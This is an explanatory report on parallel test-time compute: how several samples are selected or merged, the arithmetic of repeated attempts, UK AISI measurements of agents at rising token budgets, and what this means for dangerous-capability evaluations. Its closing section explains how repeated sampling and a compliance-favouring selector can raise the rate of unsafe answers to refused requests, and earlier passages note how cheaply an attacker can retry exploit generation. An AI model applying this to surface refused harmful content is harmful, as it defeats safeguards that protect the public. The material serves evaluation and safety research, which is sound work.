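# Parallel test-time compute and how extra inference settings change a model's risk profile

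## What parallel test-time compute is and why it can raise capability

Parallel test-time compute means having an AI model make several attempts at one request at the same time, then combining them or choosing among them. The model is usually a large language model, which produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it produces. Test time, or inference, comes after training, when the model works on people's requests. More computation at that stage can improve the answers without changing the weights, and several AI companies sell it as an option.

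The *underlying model* is the trained weights. In the *standard setting*, the model answers each request with one line of reasoning. A *higher-compute setting* gives the same underlying model more computation per request, in parallel, in sequence or both. A *sample* is one complete attempt at a request. Samples for the same request differ because the system picks each token at random, according to probabilities the model assigns. The *selector* is the step that produces the answer the user sees, by picking one sample, voting across samples or merging them. The *inference budget* is the computation allowed per task, measured in tokens, attempts, agents or money.

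The setting matters for safety because developers decide how to release a model partly based on tests, and every test runs in a particular setting. A *capability evaluation* measures what a system can do, including dangerous things such as breaking into software. A *safety evaluation* measures how a system behaves, for instance whether it refuses a harmful request. *Elicitation* is evaluators' effort to bring out a system's full ability with better prompts, tools or more attempts. Several developers have written frameworks with *capability thresholds*, levels of dangerous ability at which the developer's own rules call for stronger safeguards. The developer publishes its evaluations and safeguards for a release in a *system card* (Google's term is model card). For example, Anthropic reports in its Transparency Hub summary of the Claude Sonnet 5.5 card that it treated the model as having reached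 a level it labels CB-1, and so gave it the same protections against chemical and biological misuse as Claude Opus 5.

An evaluator who tests a model at the standard setting and assumes the score holds at a higher-compute setting relies on a *proxy result*. How inaccurate that assumption can be depends on what the extra samples add. A *saturated test*, on which scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer separates systems, cannot reveal the error, because both settings would score about the same regardless of the real difference.

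### How a system turns several samples into one answer

The simplest design is a majority vote, in which the system draws independent samples and returns the most common final answer. Wang and colleagues published this method for step-by-step reasoning in 2023 under the name self-consistency, and *BatchParScale* (2026) gives it as the first example of parallel scaling. Voting requires final answers short enough to match against one another, such as a number or a multiple-choice letter. Code needs a different selection method because two correct programs rarely match character for character.

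Best-of-n sampling scores each of n samples and returns the one with the highest score. The score can come from a separately trained model, called a verifier. *A Survey of Test-Time Compute* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes verifiers that learn from whether the final answer was right from verifiers that learn from whether each reasoning step was correct. Step-level verifiers can also grade unfinished work, but they need more human labelling. The underlying model can also grade its own samples. When the task allows it, an automatic checker scores the samples, such as a test suite for programs or proof-checking software for proofs.

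A system can also give all the samples to another model call, which writes a new answer from them. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes several variants, including a cycle in which the model writes parallel solutions, summarizes them and then uses the summary to write better solutions. In principle, a merged answer can be right even when every sample was wrong, because it can combine a correct first half from one sample with a correct second half from another. But in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026) found that one merging method became less accurate as the pool of samples grew.

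In all of these designs, each sample is generated without access to the others. Cooperating subagents don't have that restriction. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps with tools such as a command line. In the usual arrangement, described in OpenAI's guide for builders using GPT-5.6, a primary agent splits the task and delegates the parts, subagents work on them in parallel, and the primary agent merges their results.

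*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared cooperating agents with independent ones on 12 automatically scored tasks. Each agent ran the same mid-sized open model, Qwen3.8-27B, for 12 hours. Agents in a team posted notes to a shared forum and had no leader. With a budget of 100 agents, the best of ten teams of ten beat the best of 100 independent agents on 10 of the 12 tasks. On one machine-learning task, the average team scored 79.0 out of 100, while the best of ten independent agents scored 69.1, so the sharing itself helped. When the researchers replaced the forum with a manager who assigned the work, the manager became a bottleneck, and the teams did worse than independent agents on the three tasks compared. OpenAI sells a similar arrangement to the managed one, though a stronger model may manage better than the one tested.

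### The chance that at least one sample succeeds

Take a task on which a single sample succeeds with probability p. It fails with probability 1 − p. If the samples are independent, the chance that k of them all fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times, and at least one succeeds in every other case:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.2 and k = 8, the chance that all eight samples fail is 0.8^8, or about 0.17, so pass@8 is about 83%. The same model's single-sample success rate, pass@1, is 20%.

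The formula matters most for things a model does rarely. If each sample has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 8% with eight samples and 63% with a hundred. "Success" can mean any outcome an evaluator cares about, including a harmful answer that the model usually refuses to give. The rate of such answers varies from prompt to prompt.

In practice nobody knows p. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, used an estimate that is now common. They drew N samples for each problem, counted the c correct ones, and calculated the share of all possible groups of k samples that contain at least one correct sample, which is 1 − (N − c choose k) / (N choose k). For a whole benchmark, they averaged the results over the problems. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, show that calculating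 from the benchmark's average success rate instead gives too high a figure when problems differ in difficulty.

The standard reference on how much repeated attempts can help is a study by Brown and colleagues. They gave DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open model of the time, up to 250 attempts at each problem in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs with tests that show whether a fix works. The share of bugs fixed by at least one attempt rose from 15.9% to 56%, while the best published single-attempt system fixed 43%. On programming-contest problems, a very small model, Gemma-2B, went from 0.02% to 7.1% with 10,000 samples. Those models are old now, but frontier models still gain from extra attempts. On Terminal-Bench 4, a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents, Buvanesh and colleagues report that pass@5 was higher than pass@1 by 13.0 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and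 20.9 for Anthropic's Fable 5.1.

For tasks with a graded score rather than pass or fail, Wang and colleagues use a different formula. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of N samples is roughly μ + σ√(2 ln N). This rises quickly at first and then very slowly. Going from 10 samples to 100 adds about one standard deviation. In one task, agents tried to write a program that exploits a flaw in a web browser, and were scored from 0 to 16. Lone agents averaged 3.75 and teams of ten averaged 5.40. Assuming a normal distribution with the measured spread, the best of 100 lone agents would score about 5.6 and the best of ten teams about 6.8, a predicted advantage of 21% for the teams. The measured advantage was 17%. Wang and colleagues note that evaluations of single agents may understate what such teams can do.

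### What the selector loses

A correct sample in the pool helps only if the system returns it. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) expresses the success rate of a system that picks one of its samples as coverage times conversion. Coverage is the chance that a correct sample exists, and conversion is the chance that the selector returns a correct one when it does. In the example above, coverage is 83%. If conversion is 70%, the system succeeds 0.83 × 0.70, or 58%, of the time, which is well below pass@8 but still almost three times the single-sample rate.

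A system can often fail to select a correct answer even when it has generated one. Yang and colleagues drew three programs per problem from the model GLM-5 on 100 contest problems, and on 88 of them at least one program was correct. When the same model judged the programs, the system submitted a correct one on only 55 problems. In 27 of the 33 lost cases, the judging step returned no usable choice. With the same samples, returning the first available program whenever this happened raised the score to 78, and ignoring the judge and picking the program that passed the most of the example tests printed with the problem raised it to 87. Across all five models in the study, choosing by example tests picked a correct program from 453 of the 457 pools that contained one.

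Math word problems come with no such tests, and selection methods improve little on them as the number of samples grows. Brown and colleagues increased the number of samples per problem from 100 to 10,000 for a small Llama model on the MATH benchmark. Coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. Majority voting and scoring models had to choose an answer without the answer key, and their largest gain in accuracy was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

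More grading can remove only part of a selector's error, as Buvanesh and colleagues show by splitting that error into bias and variance. For a given pair of samples, one correct and one incorrect, q is the chance that the selector scores the incorrect one at least as high, and q = q² + q(1 − q). The first term is squared bias, and the second is variance, the selector's inconsistency from one grading to the next. Grading the pair many times and averaging the scores pushes the variance towards zero, but for some pairs the averaged scores favour the incorrect sample, and further grading only makes that mistake more stable. In their experiments, with two fairly small models grading 128 of their own samples per problem, the best method levelled off 14.3 points below pass@128 on average. They estimate that with ever more grading, bias would make up 91% to 99% of the remaining error.

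The gain from parallel compute therefore depends heavily on whether there is an easy and reliable way to check answers to the task. An attacker can check an exploit by running it against a copy of the target software. Conversion is then close to 100%, and the attacker gets nearly the full 83%. A laboratory protocol for a dangerous pathogen has no comparable check, because testing it takes equipment, materials and weeks of work. If only one of eight protocols is right, the set is worth much less to someone who can't tell which one it is.

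### When a vote helps

People usually use majority voting to select an answer when they have no checker, but it can lower accuracy. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the system takes five independent votes, each correct with probability p. The right answer wins if it gets at least three votes, which happens with probability 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵. Voting makes the system more likely to give whichever answer the model already leans towards, so it raises an accuracy of 60% per sample to 68% but lowers one of 40% to 32%.

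When there are more than two possible answers, the right one wins if it gets more votes than any other, even without a majority. An answer that the model gives 30% of the time wins if the other 70% of its responses are spread across many different answers. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves in general that, as the number of votes grows, the chance that the right answer beats a given wrong answer goes to 1 if the model produces the right answer more often than the wrong one, and to 0 if it produces it less often.

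On hard questions, voting often lowers accuracy. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports tests of two small models on 198 difficult science problems. Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the problems for a Qwen model and on 65.7% for a Llama model. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because it rose a great deal on a few problems. Agreement among samples is also a weak sign of correctness. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026), the consensus was right only 42% to 83% of the time, depending on the model and the test, even in the fifth of runs with the strongest agreement.

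The choice of selector can therefore matter more than the number of samples. If a model answers a misleading yes-or-no question correctly 20% of the time, five samples include at least one right answer in 67% of cases, but a majority vote over them is right in 6%.

### Why samples from one model overlap

Under the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785, a majority vote of a large enough group is almost always right if each voter is right more than half the time and the voters err independently. Samples from one model do not err independently, and *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), an account of a mathematics competition for AI systems, gives the usual correction. If the errors of any two samples have correlation ρ, then N samples are worth N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. At ρ = 0.3, eight samples are worth 2.6 independent samples, and adding more can never raise that above 1/ρ, about 3.3.

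Measured correlations can be far higher. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) studies Fermi estimation, which means making rough guesses at unknown quantities. Errors in two draws from the same small model correlated at 0.906, so 30 draws were worth about 1.1 independent ones. On a given question, the model erred in the same direction every time. Subtracting the average error on each question almost eliminated the correlation, which shows that the remaining, random error was independent between draws. Errors in draws from different models still correlated at 0.591, so mixing models helps somewhat, but they also share much of their error.

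The correction applies to votes and averages. With a perfect checker, one correct sample is enough, but overlap between samples still lowers the success rate. Suppose only one of two approaches can solve a task, and it works 40% of the time. If the model picks between them with equal chance and uses the same approach for all eight samples, a single sample still succeeds 20% of the time overall. At least one of the eight succeeds in about 49% of cases, compared with 83% if the samples were independent, because half the time all eight use the approach that can't work.

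Wu, Goyal and Raghunathan (2025), in *Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling*, observed something close to this. They trained models on an arithmetic puzzle that two different search procedures can solve, and on many puzzles a model used one procedure almost exclusively. When they trained a separate model for each procedure and split the samples evenly between them, success within 1,024 attempts rose by up to 8%, and by up to 20% on puzzles that only one procedure could handle. Instructions in the prompt seem to be a poor substitute. *Model Capability Dominates* reports that using prompts to assign each voter a different strategy did not work, and Wu and colleagues describe prompting as unreliable for strategies the model rarely uses. Their own method changes the weights, so a user with a fixed underlying model cannot apply it.

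### More samples or longer reasoning

Sequential compute uses the budget on one attempt. The model reasons for longer, checks its steps and revises, and each new token can draw on everything before it. Anthropic's *Claude’s extended thinking* (2025), published with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reports that accuracy on mathematics questions rose with the logarithm of the number of thinking tokens. Parallel samples can't draw on one another, but they run at the same time, so the user waits about as long as the slowest sample takes, plus the time to select an answer.

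For a fixed budget, several shorter attempts often do better than one long one. *Does Thinking More Always Help?* (2025) reports that accuracy does not rise steadily as a single reasoning trace gets longer, and recommends splitting the same number of tokens across several paths and taking a vote on the answer. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern with agents on the one task where they varied session length. Doubling the session from 6 hours to 12 raised the average score from 52.0 to 52.7, while two cooperating agents with 6 hours each raised it by 5.4 points on the same budget as the 12-hour session.

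Parallel sampling also has limited benefit on problems the model almost never solves. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) argues that once the easier problems are solved, each further one often takes exponentially more samples, so progress requires more work on individual answers. The pass@k formula supports this. At a success rate of one in a million, a thousand samples have a 0.1% chance of containing a success. If longer reasoning raises that rate to one in a hundred, a thousand samples almost certainly contain one.

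Unlike sampling, revision can spoil a correct answer. Yang and colleagues express the net change in accuracy as (1 − p)r − pd, where p is the initial accuracy, r is the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and d is the share of right answers it spoils. When they tested DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 160 office-type tasks in simulated apps, adding a review by the same model after every two steps reduced the number of tasks solved from 78 to 55. Parallel compute is also hard to use on these tasks, because an agent that has sent an email cannot discard the attempt and try again. Yang and colleagues therefore had the agents compare several plans and carry out one. Best-of-n over complete actions needs a copy of the environment for every sample.

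Products often use both kinds at once. Google's *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app* describes a mode that generates many ideas together, revises or combines them over time, and thinks for longer.

### Product settings, test metrics and a user's own retries

Discussions of parallel compute often conflate a setting that a developer sells, a metric that evaluators report, and something any user can do on their own.

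Developers offer extra test-time compute as a product setting. According to OpenAI's developer documentation for GPT-5.6, customers keep the model they have chosen and switch its reasoning mode to "pro"; they choose how hard the model reasons separately. Another GPT-5.6 setting, ultra, coordinates four agents in parallel by default, according to OpenAI's launch material. The customer gets one answer, and the developer controls how many samples or agents are used to produce it and how the system selects among them. A named mode may also use different weights from the standard product. Google says it trained the model behind Deep Think with new reinforcement learning techniques to encourage it to use long reasoning paths. Published comparisons can therefore mix the effect of extra compute with the effect of a different model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think* describes a mode built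 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, but compares its score of 84.6% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-2 with 31.1% for the older Gemini 3 Pro. Some of that difference may come from the newer underlying model.

Pass@k, by contrast, is a measurement. The evaluator holds the answer key and counts a problem as solved if any of k samples is right, which is equivalent to having a perfect selector. A given product might not have returned that sample. Developers use different metrics, sometimes several in a single system card. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of developers' test methods, describes one developer that reported pass@12 for hacking challenges, often pass@1 for tests of self-improvement, and consensus@32 (the majority answer of 32 samples) for multiple-choice questions on biological risk. These three metrics involve different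 inference budgets and different selectors. A developer may also report a score for a setup it has not released. Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84.8% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, using a trained scoring model and computing power equivalent to 256 samples, and said in the same post that the released model did not offer parallel compute.

Anyone with access to a model can retry without a special setting by submitting the same request eight times, by hand or with a few lines of code, and choosing among the answers. Brown and colleagues found that five attempts per bug with DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 29.6% of the SWE-bench Lite bugs, compared with 26.7% for one attempt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 24.0% for one with GPT-4o, at less than a third of the price of either. Withholding a higher-compute setting therefore does little to stop a user who has a working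 checker, such as the attacker with a copy of the target software. The setting adds most for a user who cannot judge the samples, because it comes with a selector.

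## How the UK AI Security Institute measured agents at rising compute budgets

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has measured how agents' scores change as their inference budget grows. Its post *More compute, more capability* (2026) presents the results to a general audience. Most of them come from *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a technical paper in which five AISI researchers tested 12 models on seven benchmarks. The post also contains figures that are not in the paper, including the time horizons discussed below, and AISI lists a second technical paper as forthcoming.

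### Models, tasks and budgets

The main experiment compared three successive models each from Anthropic (Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4). These models date from May 2025 to March 2026, so they don't include any of today's leading models. All six attempted the same five benchmarks. Three gave the model tools and a working environment: Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks), SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software projects) and FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics). The other two, HealthBench Hard (clinical questions) and Humanity's Last Exam, or HLE (expert questions from many fields), tested question answering without tools.

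McFadyen and colleagues added earlier AISI data on two cybersecurity tests. Ten models attempted the first, a suite of 71 capture-the-flag challenges in which a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string. Five models attempted the second, The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Both groups of models included Anthropic's Mythos Preview, from April 2026.

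A run is one complete attempt at a task, which this report earlier called a sample. Each run could use 5 to 30 million tokens on the main benchmarks, 50 million on the capture-the-flag challenges and 100 million on The Last Ones. These totals count what the model reads as well as what it writes. On the main benchmarks, whenever a run's history passed 130,000 tokens, the software replaced the older part with a summary written by the model. The model could submit up to 999 answers per run, but a separate model ended the run if three submissions in a row amounted to the same answer.

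The researchers ran each model ten times on each task. In five runs, the model received only an acknowledgement after each submission. In the other five, it was told whether its answer was right or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned. The researchers deliberately used simple methods to find a lower bound on the capabilities that extra compute can elicit.

The scoring counts a run as a success from its first correct submission onwards, even if the model received no feedback and later submitted something wrong. This is generous because it assumes a perfect selector within each run. When McFadyen and colleagues instead scored only the first or last submission of the no-feedback runs, solve rates fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models reached a correct answer and then moved away from it.

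### What larger budgets added

The table gives averages over the six models in the main experiment. The usual budget is the one typical in published results, or the top of the range where practice varies. The last column is calculated from those averages by dividing each gain by the number of tenfold increases between the two budgets.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested cap (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
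|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| HLE | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench Hard | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Relative to the size of the budget increase, Terminal-Bench scores rose faster than HLE scores. Terminal-Bench's raw gain was nearly as small as HealthBench's, but its usual budget was already close to the cap. AISI's post starts from a lower budget and reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. The FrontierMath figure is the least reliable in the table because it comes from 12 tasks and the gain varied widely between models.

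To decide whether a curve had flattened, McFadyen and colleagues measured its slope over the last doubling of the budget:

g = (y(cap) − y(cap/2)) / log₁₀(2)

Here y is the score, and g is in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. The Institute treated a g below 1 as a plateau. If a score rises by 2 points over the last doubling of tokens, g is 2 / 0.301, or about 6.6, so the score is still improving. By this measure, all six models were still improving on Terminal-Bench at the cap, as were all ten on the capture-the-flag challenges. On HealthBench, all six had levelled off within the usual budget.

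The cybersecurity results depended heavily on very large budgets. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026), a March post written with the security firm Irregular, reports that about 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same amount to the success rate. No model finished the attack called The Last Ones with less than 30 million tokens, and three of the five models were still getting further into it at 100 million.

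Some of the flat curves may be due more to the set-up than to the models. In the no-feedback runs on FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, between 92% and 100% of runs ended with tokens left over because the model kept repeating an answer. A different set-up might have used those tokens, for instance by having the model start again.

### Second tries and feedback

Letting a model submit more than once helped on every main benchmark. Counting any correct submission, instead of only the first, raised the success rate by 6.4 points on FrontierMath, 10.4 on Terminal-Bench, 14.2 on HealthBench, 14.4 on SWE-Bench Pro and 17.3 on HLE. For this comparison, a HealthBench answer counts as a success if it scores above the median of 0.38. Nearly all of the gain came within three or four submissions on three of the benchmarks, and within 12 or 13 on HLE.

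Feedback mattered most on HLE, where resubmission added 25.2 points if the model learned whether each answer was right and 9.3 if it did not. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16.0 and 12.7 points. Feedback had no statistically significant effect on eventual success on the other three benchmarks, although on Terminal-Bench most of the gain came by the fifth submission with feedback, instead of the fourteenth without it.

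The HLE figure probably has the least bearing on real use, because someone with a hard chemistry question has no answer key for deciding whether the model should keep trying. McFadyen and colleagues say that such feedback is most realistic where a checker already exists, as with running code or formal proofs. Attackers can also test whether an exploit works, so the generous condition is the more realistic one for cybersecurity.

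### One long run or ten short ones

McFadyen and colleagues also compared using a fixed number of tokens for one long run with splitting them equally among ten shorter runs, counting a task as solved if at least one of the ten succeeded. At the full budget, ten short runs raised the success rate from 41.7% to 60.6% on HLE and from 50.1% to 78.4% on HealthBench. The improvement was 6.3 points on Terminal-Bench and only 2.8 on both FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro.

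Splitting the budget across runs helps only if each run still has enough tokens to make progress on the task. Ten runs overtook one long run at a total of about 23,000 tokens on HealthBench, about 219,000 on HLE, and at least 23 million on SWE-Bench Pro.

Ten tries also give a lenient grader ten chances to pass a wrong answer, and a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, graded both HLE and HealthBench. This hardly matters on HLE, where GPT-4o-mini accepted 1 of 2,186 wrong submissions in a subset that the researchers regraded with two stronger models. On HealthBench, it scored 17% of submissions more than 0.2 too high and 18% more than 0.2 too low. Although McFadyen and colleagues argue that these errors cancel out, as they would in an average, random errors push this result upwards because one score above the cut-off in any of ten runs counts as success. Some of the 28-point gain on HealthBench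 is therefore probably spurious.

Newer models benefited less from splitting a fixed compute budget across several runs. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short runs than with one long run using the same total compute. Parallel settings may still help newer models in practice, because a product that runs several samples usually uses more compute in total. The pass@5 gains on Terminal-Bench 4 described earlier came from adding attempts in this way.

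### Why newer models can gain more

McFadyen and colleagues separate progress between model generations into reach (which tasks a model solves in at least two runs), reliability (how often it solves them) and efficiency (how many tokens it needs). Newer models had greater reach on all six benchmarks in this analysis, which left out The Last Ones. They were more reliable on all but HealthBench and more efficient on four of the six.

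Whether newer models also get more out of each additional token depends on the benchmark. The researchers measured how steeply each model's score climbed once it had begun to succeed, and used a rank correlation to compare that steepness with release dates. The correlation is 1 if every newer model has a steeper climb than every older one, and 0 if there is no relationship. It was 0.94 for the capture-the-flag challenges, 0.60 for both FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench, 0.20 for SWE-Bench Pro, and close to zero for HLE and HealthBench. This is strong evidence that newer models gain disproportionately from compute in cybersecurity, and some evidence that they do in mathematics and command-line work. Each benchmark outside cybersecurity had six models, so even the 0.60 is only suggestive.

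AISI suggests that task length explains why higher budgets raise newer models' scores more than older models' scores. Across 211 software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks, it compared the fewest tokens used in a successful run on each task with the time a skilled person would need. Token use rose as a power of human time, with an exponent between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes a person twice as long needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. A fixed cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. This has little effect on an older model's score, since it would have failed those tasks anyway, but it lowers the score of a newer model that could have finished them.

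On this account, much of the apparent growth in compute use comes from models doing longer tasks. In *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Greenblatt (2026) separates this from cases where a model's spending rises relative to what a human would cost on the same task. The distinction matters for cost, but an evaluator who sets a tight compute cap will miss the capability in both cases.

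### How a budget can change a threshold judgement

AISI summarizes capture-the-flag results as an 80% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human expert time, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For one recent model, the estimate was about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 4 hours with 50 million. If a developer's framework called for stronger safeguards at a two-hour horizon, the same model would reach that threshold only when tested with the larger budget.

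Changing the token budget can also change how models rank. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) shows Mythos Preview slightly ahead of GPT-5.5 on the six longest tasks under the 2.5-million-token cap, but not ahead without the cap.

The apparent speed of progress also depends on the token cap. For models from the past year, AISI's fitted trend in time horizons is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. At that ratio, a time horizon that doubles every four months under the lower cap would double about every two and a half months under the higher one.

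AISI's largest horizon estimates, for the best current models, are roughly 2 hours with the small budget and 14 hours with the large one. But the longest task in the suite takes 12 hours, according to AISI's earlier post, and only six take eight hours or more, so the 14-hour figure is an extrapolation from a nearly saturated test. AISI explained in the same post that it kept the low cap because without it models succeeded too often for a horizon to be calculated. The 2-hour figure can also mislead, because Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt within 2.5 million tokens. The example of 40 minutes and 4 hours is safer, since both values lie within the range of the tasks.

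### Publishing a curve instead of a score

McFadyen and colleagues recommend that evaluators report capability as a function of inference compute, state the rules on resubmission, feedback and parallel runs, and compare models at matched budgets. Noam Brown made much the same proposal in an ICML 2026 talk, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, and added that developers' preparedness frameworks should account for realistic high-compute use. However, of the 61 published sources that McFadyen and colleagues reviewed, 69% gave no token limit and 56% did not give the number of independent runs per task.

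In a July note on measuring agents, the nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) points out that a single score is enough for tests where performance barely changes with spending. HealthBench would qualify, at least under AISI's set-up. But someone has to run a test at several budgets to find out whether it qualifies.

AISI's curves can also misstate how much a larger budget helps. AISI drew them by following long runs and recording when each success arrived. METR warns that running the agent separately under each limit can give different results, because an agent that expects to work for a day may plan differently from one that expects a week. If a model would have hurried under a 1-million-token limit, AISI's curve understates its score at 1 million tokens and overstates the benefit of a larger budget. METR says that nobody knows how large this effect is.

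Token counts can also cause confusion, because an agent's software sends much of the same history back to the model at every step, and evaluators can include or exclude these repeated (cached) tokens. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), a study that gave agents 100 million tokens per task, argues that on a logarithmic scale this choice moves a curve sideways without changing its shape. Either count therefore works for judging whether a curve has flattened, but two published scores at "10 million tokens" may not be comparable if they count differently. A second axis in dollars would help.

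#### Cost

According to AISI's March post, a run with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and less than $60 at most. At that average, five runs on each of 71 challenges would cost around $3,600 per model, which a company that trains frontier models can easily afford.

If each doubling of the budget adds the same number of points, each further point costs more than the last. According to AISI, a recent model used up to 1 billion tokens on MirrorCode, a test in which models rebuild existing programs. At $60 per 50 million tokens, a billion-token run costs $1,200, and five such runs on each of 71 tasks would cost about $426,000. AISI's answer is to reserve very large budgets for the hardest tasks and to develop ways of forecasting expensive results from cheaper runs. Until those forecasts have a track record, estimates of performance at the largest budgets will often be guesses.

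#### Where to stop

AISI is trying to define a "minimum informative budget" as the plateau where more compute no longer brings new tasks within reach. However, some curves had no plateau within the tested range, and the plateau shifts with each generation of models. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) found diminishing returns and eventual plateaus in every release period he examined, which offers some reassurance that useful budgets have a limit. He also found that the budget at which scores peaked had grown over time on most benchmarks. His comparison over time uses question-answering benchmarks, which are weak evidence about agents that work for hours.

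Irregular suggests looking at cost per success, the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. For example, ten $2 runs might produce one success, ten $10 runs six, and ten $40 runs seven. The cost per success would be $20, about $17, and about $57, so the middle budget is the cheapest way to get results. Setting the budget this way is sensible for avoiding wasted money on runs that have already gone wrong. But that budget is too low as an upper limit for a safety test, because an attacker who needs one particular exploit may be willing to pay $57 for it.

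#### What an attacker could afford

*Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, calls a model's absolute capability ceiling "an increasingly elusive target". It recommends that evaluators ask what an actor with given resources could get out of the model in a given time. A curve of score against compute budget suits that question well, since a reader can look up the score for a petty criminal's budget and for an organized group's.

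By that standard, 2.5 million tokens is far too low an estimate of what an attacker would use. Almost anyone can pay $60 for a run. Failed runs add to the cost, but at $10 a run and a 5% success rate, a success still costs only $200 on average. In earlier work, *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) also found that a small budget, eight hours of computing on one H100 (a high-end AI chip), markedly improved hacking ability. A state could spend millions on a single target, and no evaluator will spend that much on every task in a test suite.

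Affordable budgets also grow after a model's release. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a broad benchmark index falls by a factor of about 73 a year, although his estimates range from 27 to 32,000 depending on the method. Much of the fall comes from newer, more efficient models, so the estimate does not apply directly to a model already on sale. Still, a budget chosen to represent an attacker with little money will probably be too small a year later.

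### Settings whose selector is secret

These curves don't cover commercial higher-compute settings such as Pro or Deep Think modes, because McFadyen and colleagues tested only ordinary models in AISI's own agent software. To place a product on a curve, an outsider would need to know how many tokens it uses per request and how often its selector keeps a correct answer when one is available. The curves don't contain this information, so the outsider would depend on the developer to disclose it.

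AISI's figures for parallel runs could be too high or too low. They may be too high because AISI assumed a perfect selector, one that always picks the correct answer if any run finds it. On HLE, at least one of ten short runs was right 60.6% of the time, but a selector that picked the correct answer in 70% of those cases would be right only 42% of the time overall, about the same as one long run. The figures may be too low because AISI left out more elaborate methods, such as using a verifier to steer the search or having agents share their work. A developer that has tuned such methods to its own model could beat the published curve.

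An evaluator with access to the product can test it directly and record the score and the price per request, which gives one point on a chart of capability against price. That point describes the setting only on the day of the test, since the developer can change the number of samples or the selector without changing the model's name.

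## How repeated sampling changes refusal failure rates

With extra samples, the share of harmful requests that end in an unsafe answer can rise, fall or stay the same, depending on how the selector treats unsafe samples. The effect on task success is more predictable, since extra samples make a system more likely to solve a task when the selector is good.

### What the selector does with an unsafe sample

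Suppose each sample has a 2% chance of being unsafe, and a higher-compute setting draws eight independent samples and returns one. If the selector picks at random, or by any other criterion unrelated to safety, the unsafe rate stays at 2%. If it always picks an unsafe, more compliant answer when there is one, the rate rises to about 15%, which is the chance that at least one of the eight samples is unsafe (1 − 0.98^8, by the pass@k formula). If it always picks a safe answer when there is one, it fails only when all eight samples are unsafe, which has a probability of about 3 in 100 trillion (0.02^8).

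Real selectors probably fall between these extremes. If a selector is three times as likely to pick any given unsafe sample as any given safe one, the failure rate rises from 2% to about 4.7%. Such a preference can arise unintentionally, since a scoring model that learned to reward complete and useful answers may rate a detailed unsafe answer above a refusal.

If the system can sort answers into refusals and compliance, majority voting makes refusal even more likely on requests the model nearly always refuses, and compliance even more likely on borderline requests it answers more than half the time. Merging samples into one answer has less predictable effects, because the final model call might refuse or might copy unsafe material that appeared in only one sample.

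OpenAI has applied refusal results from the standard setting to its higher-compute Pro settings. A developer that does this assumes that the selector does not favour unsafe answers. That assumption may well be true, but tests in the standard setting provide no evidence about it because the model generates only one answer, so no selection takes place.

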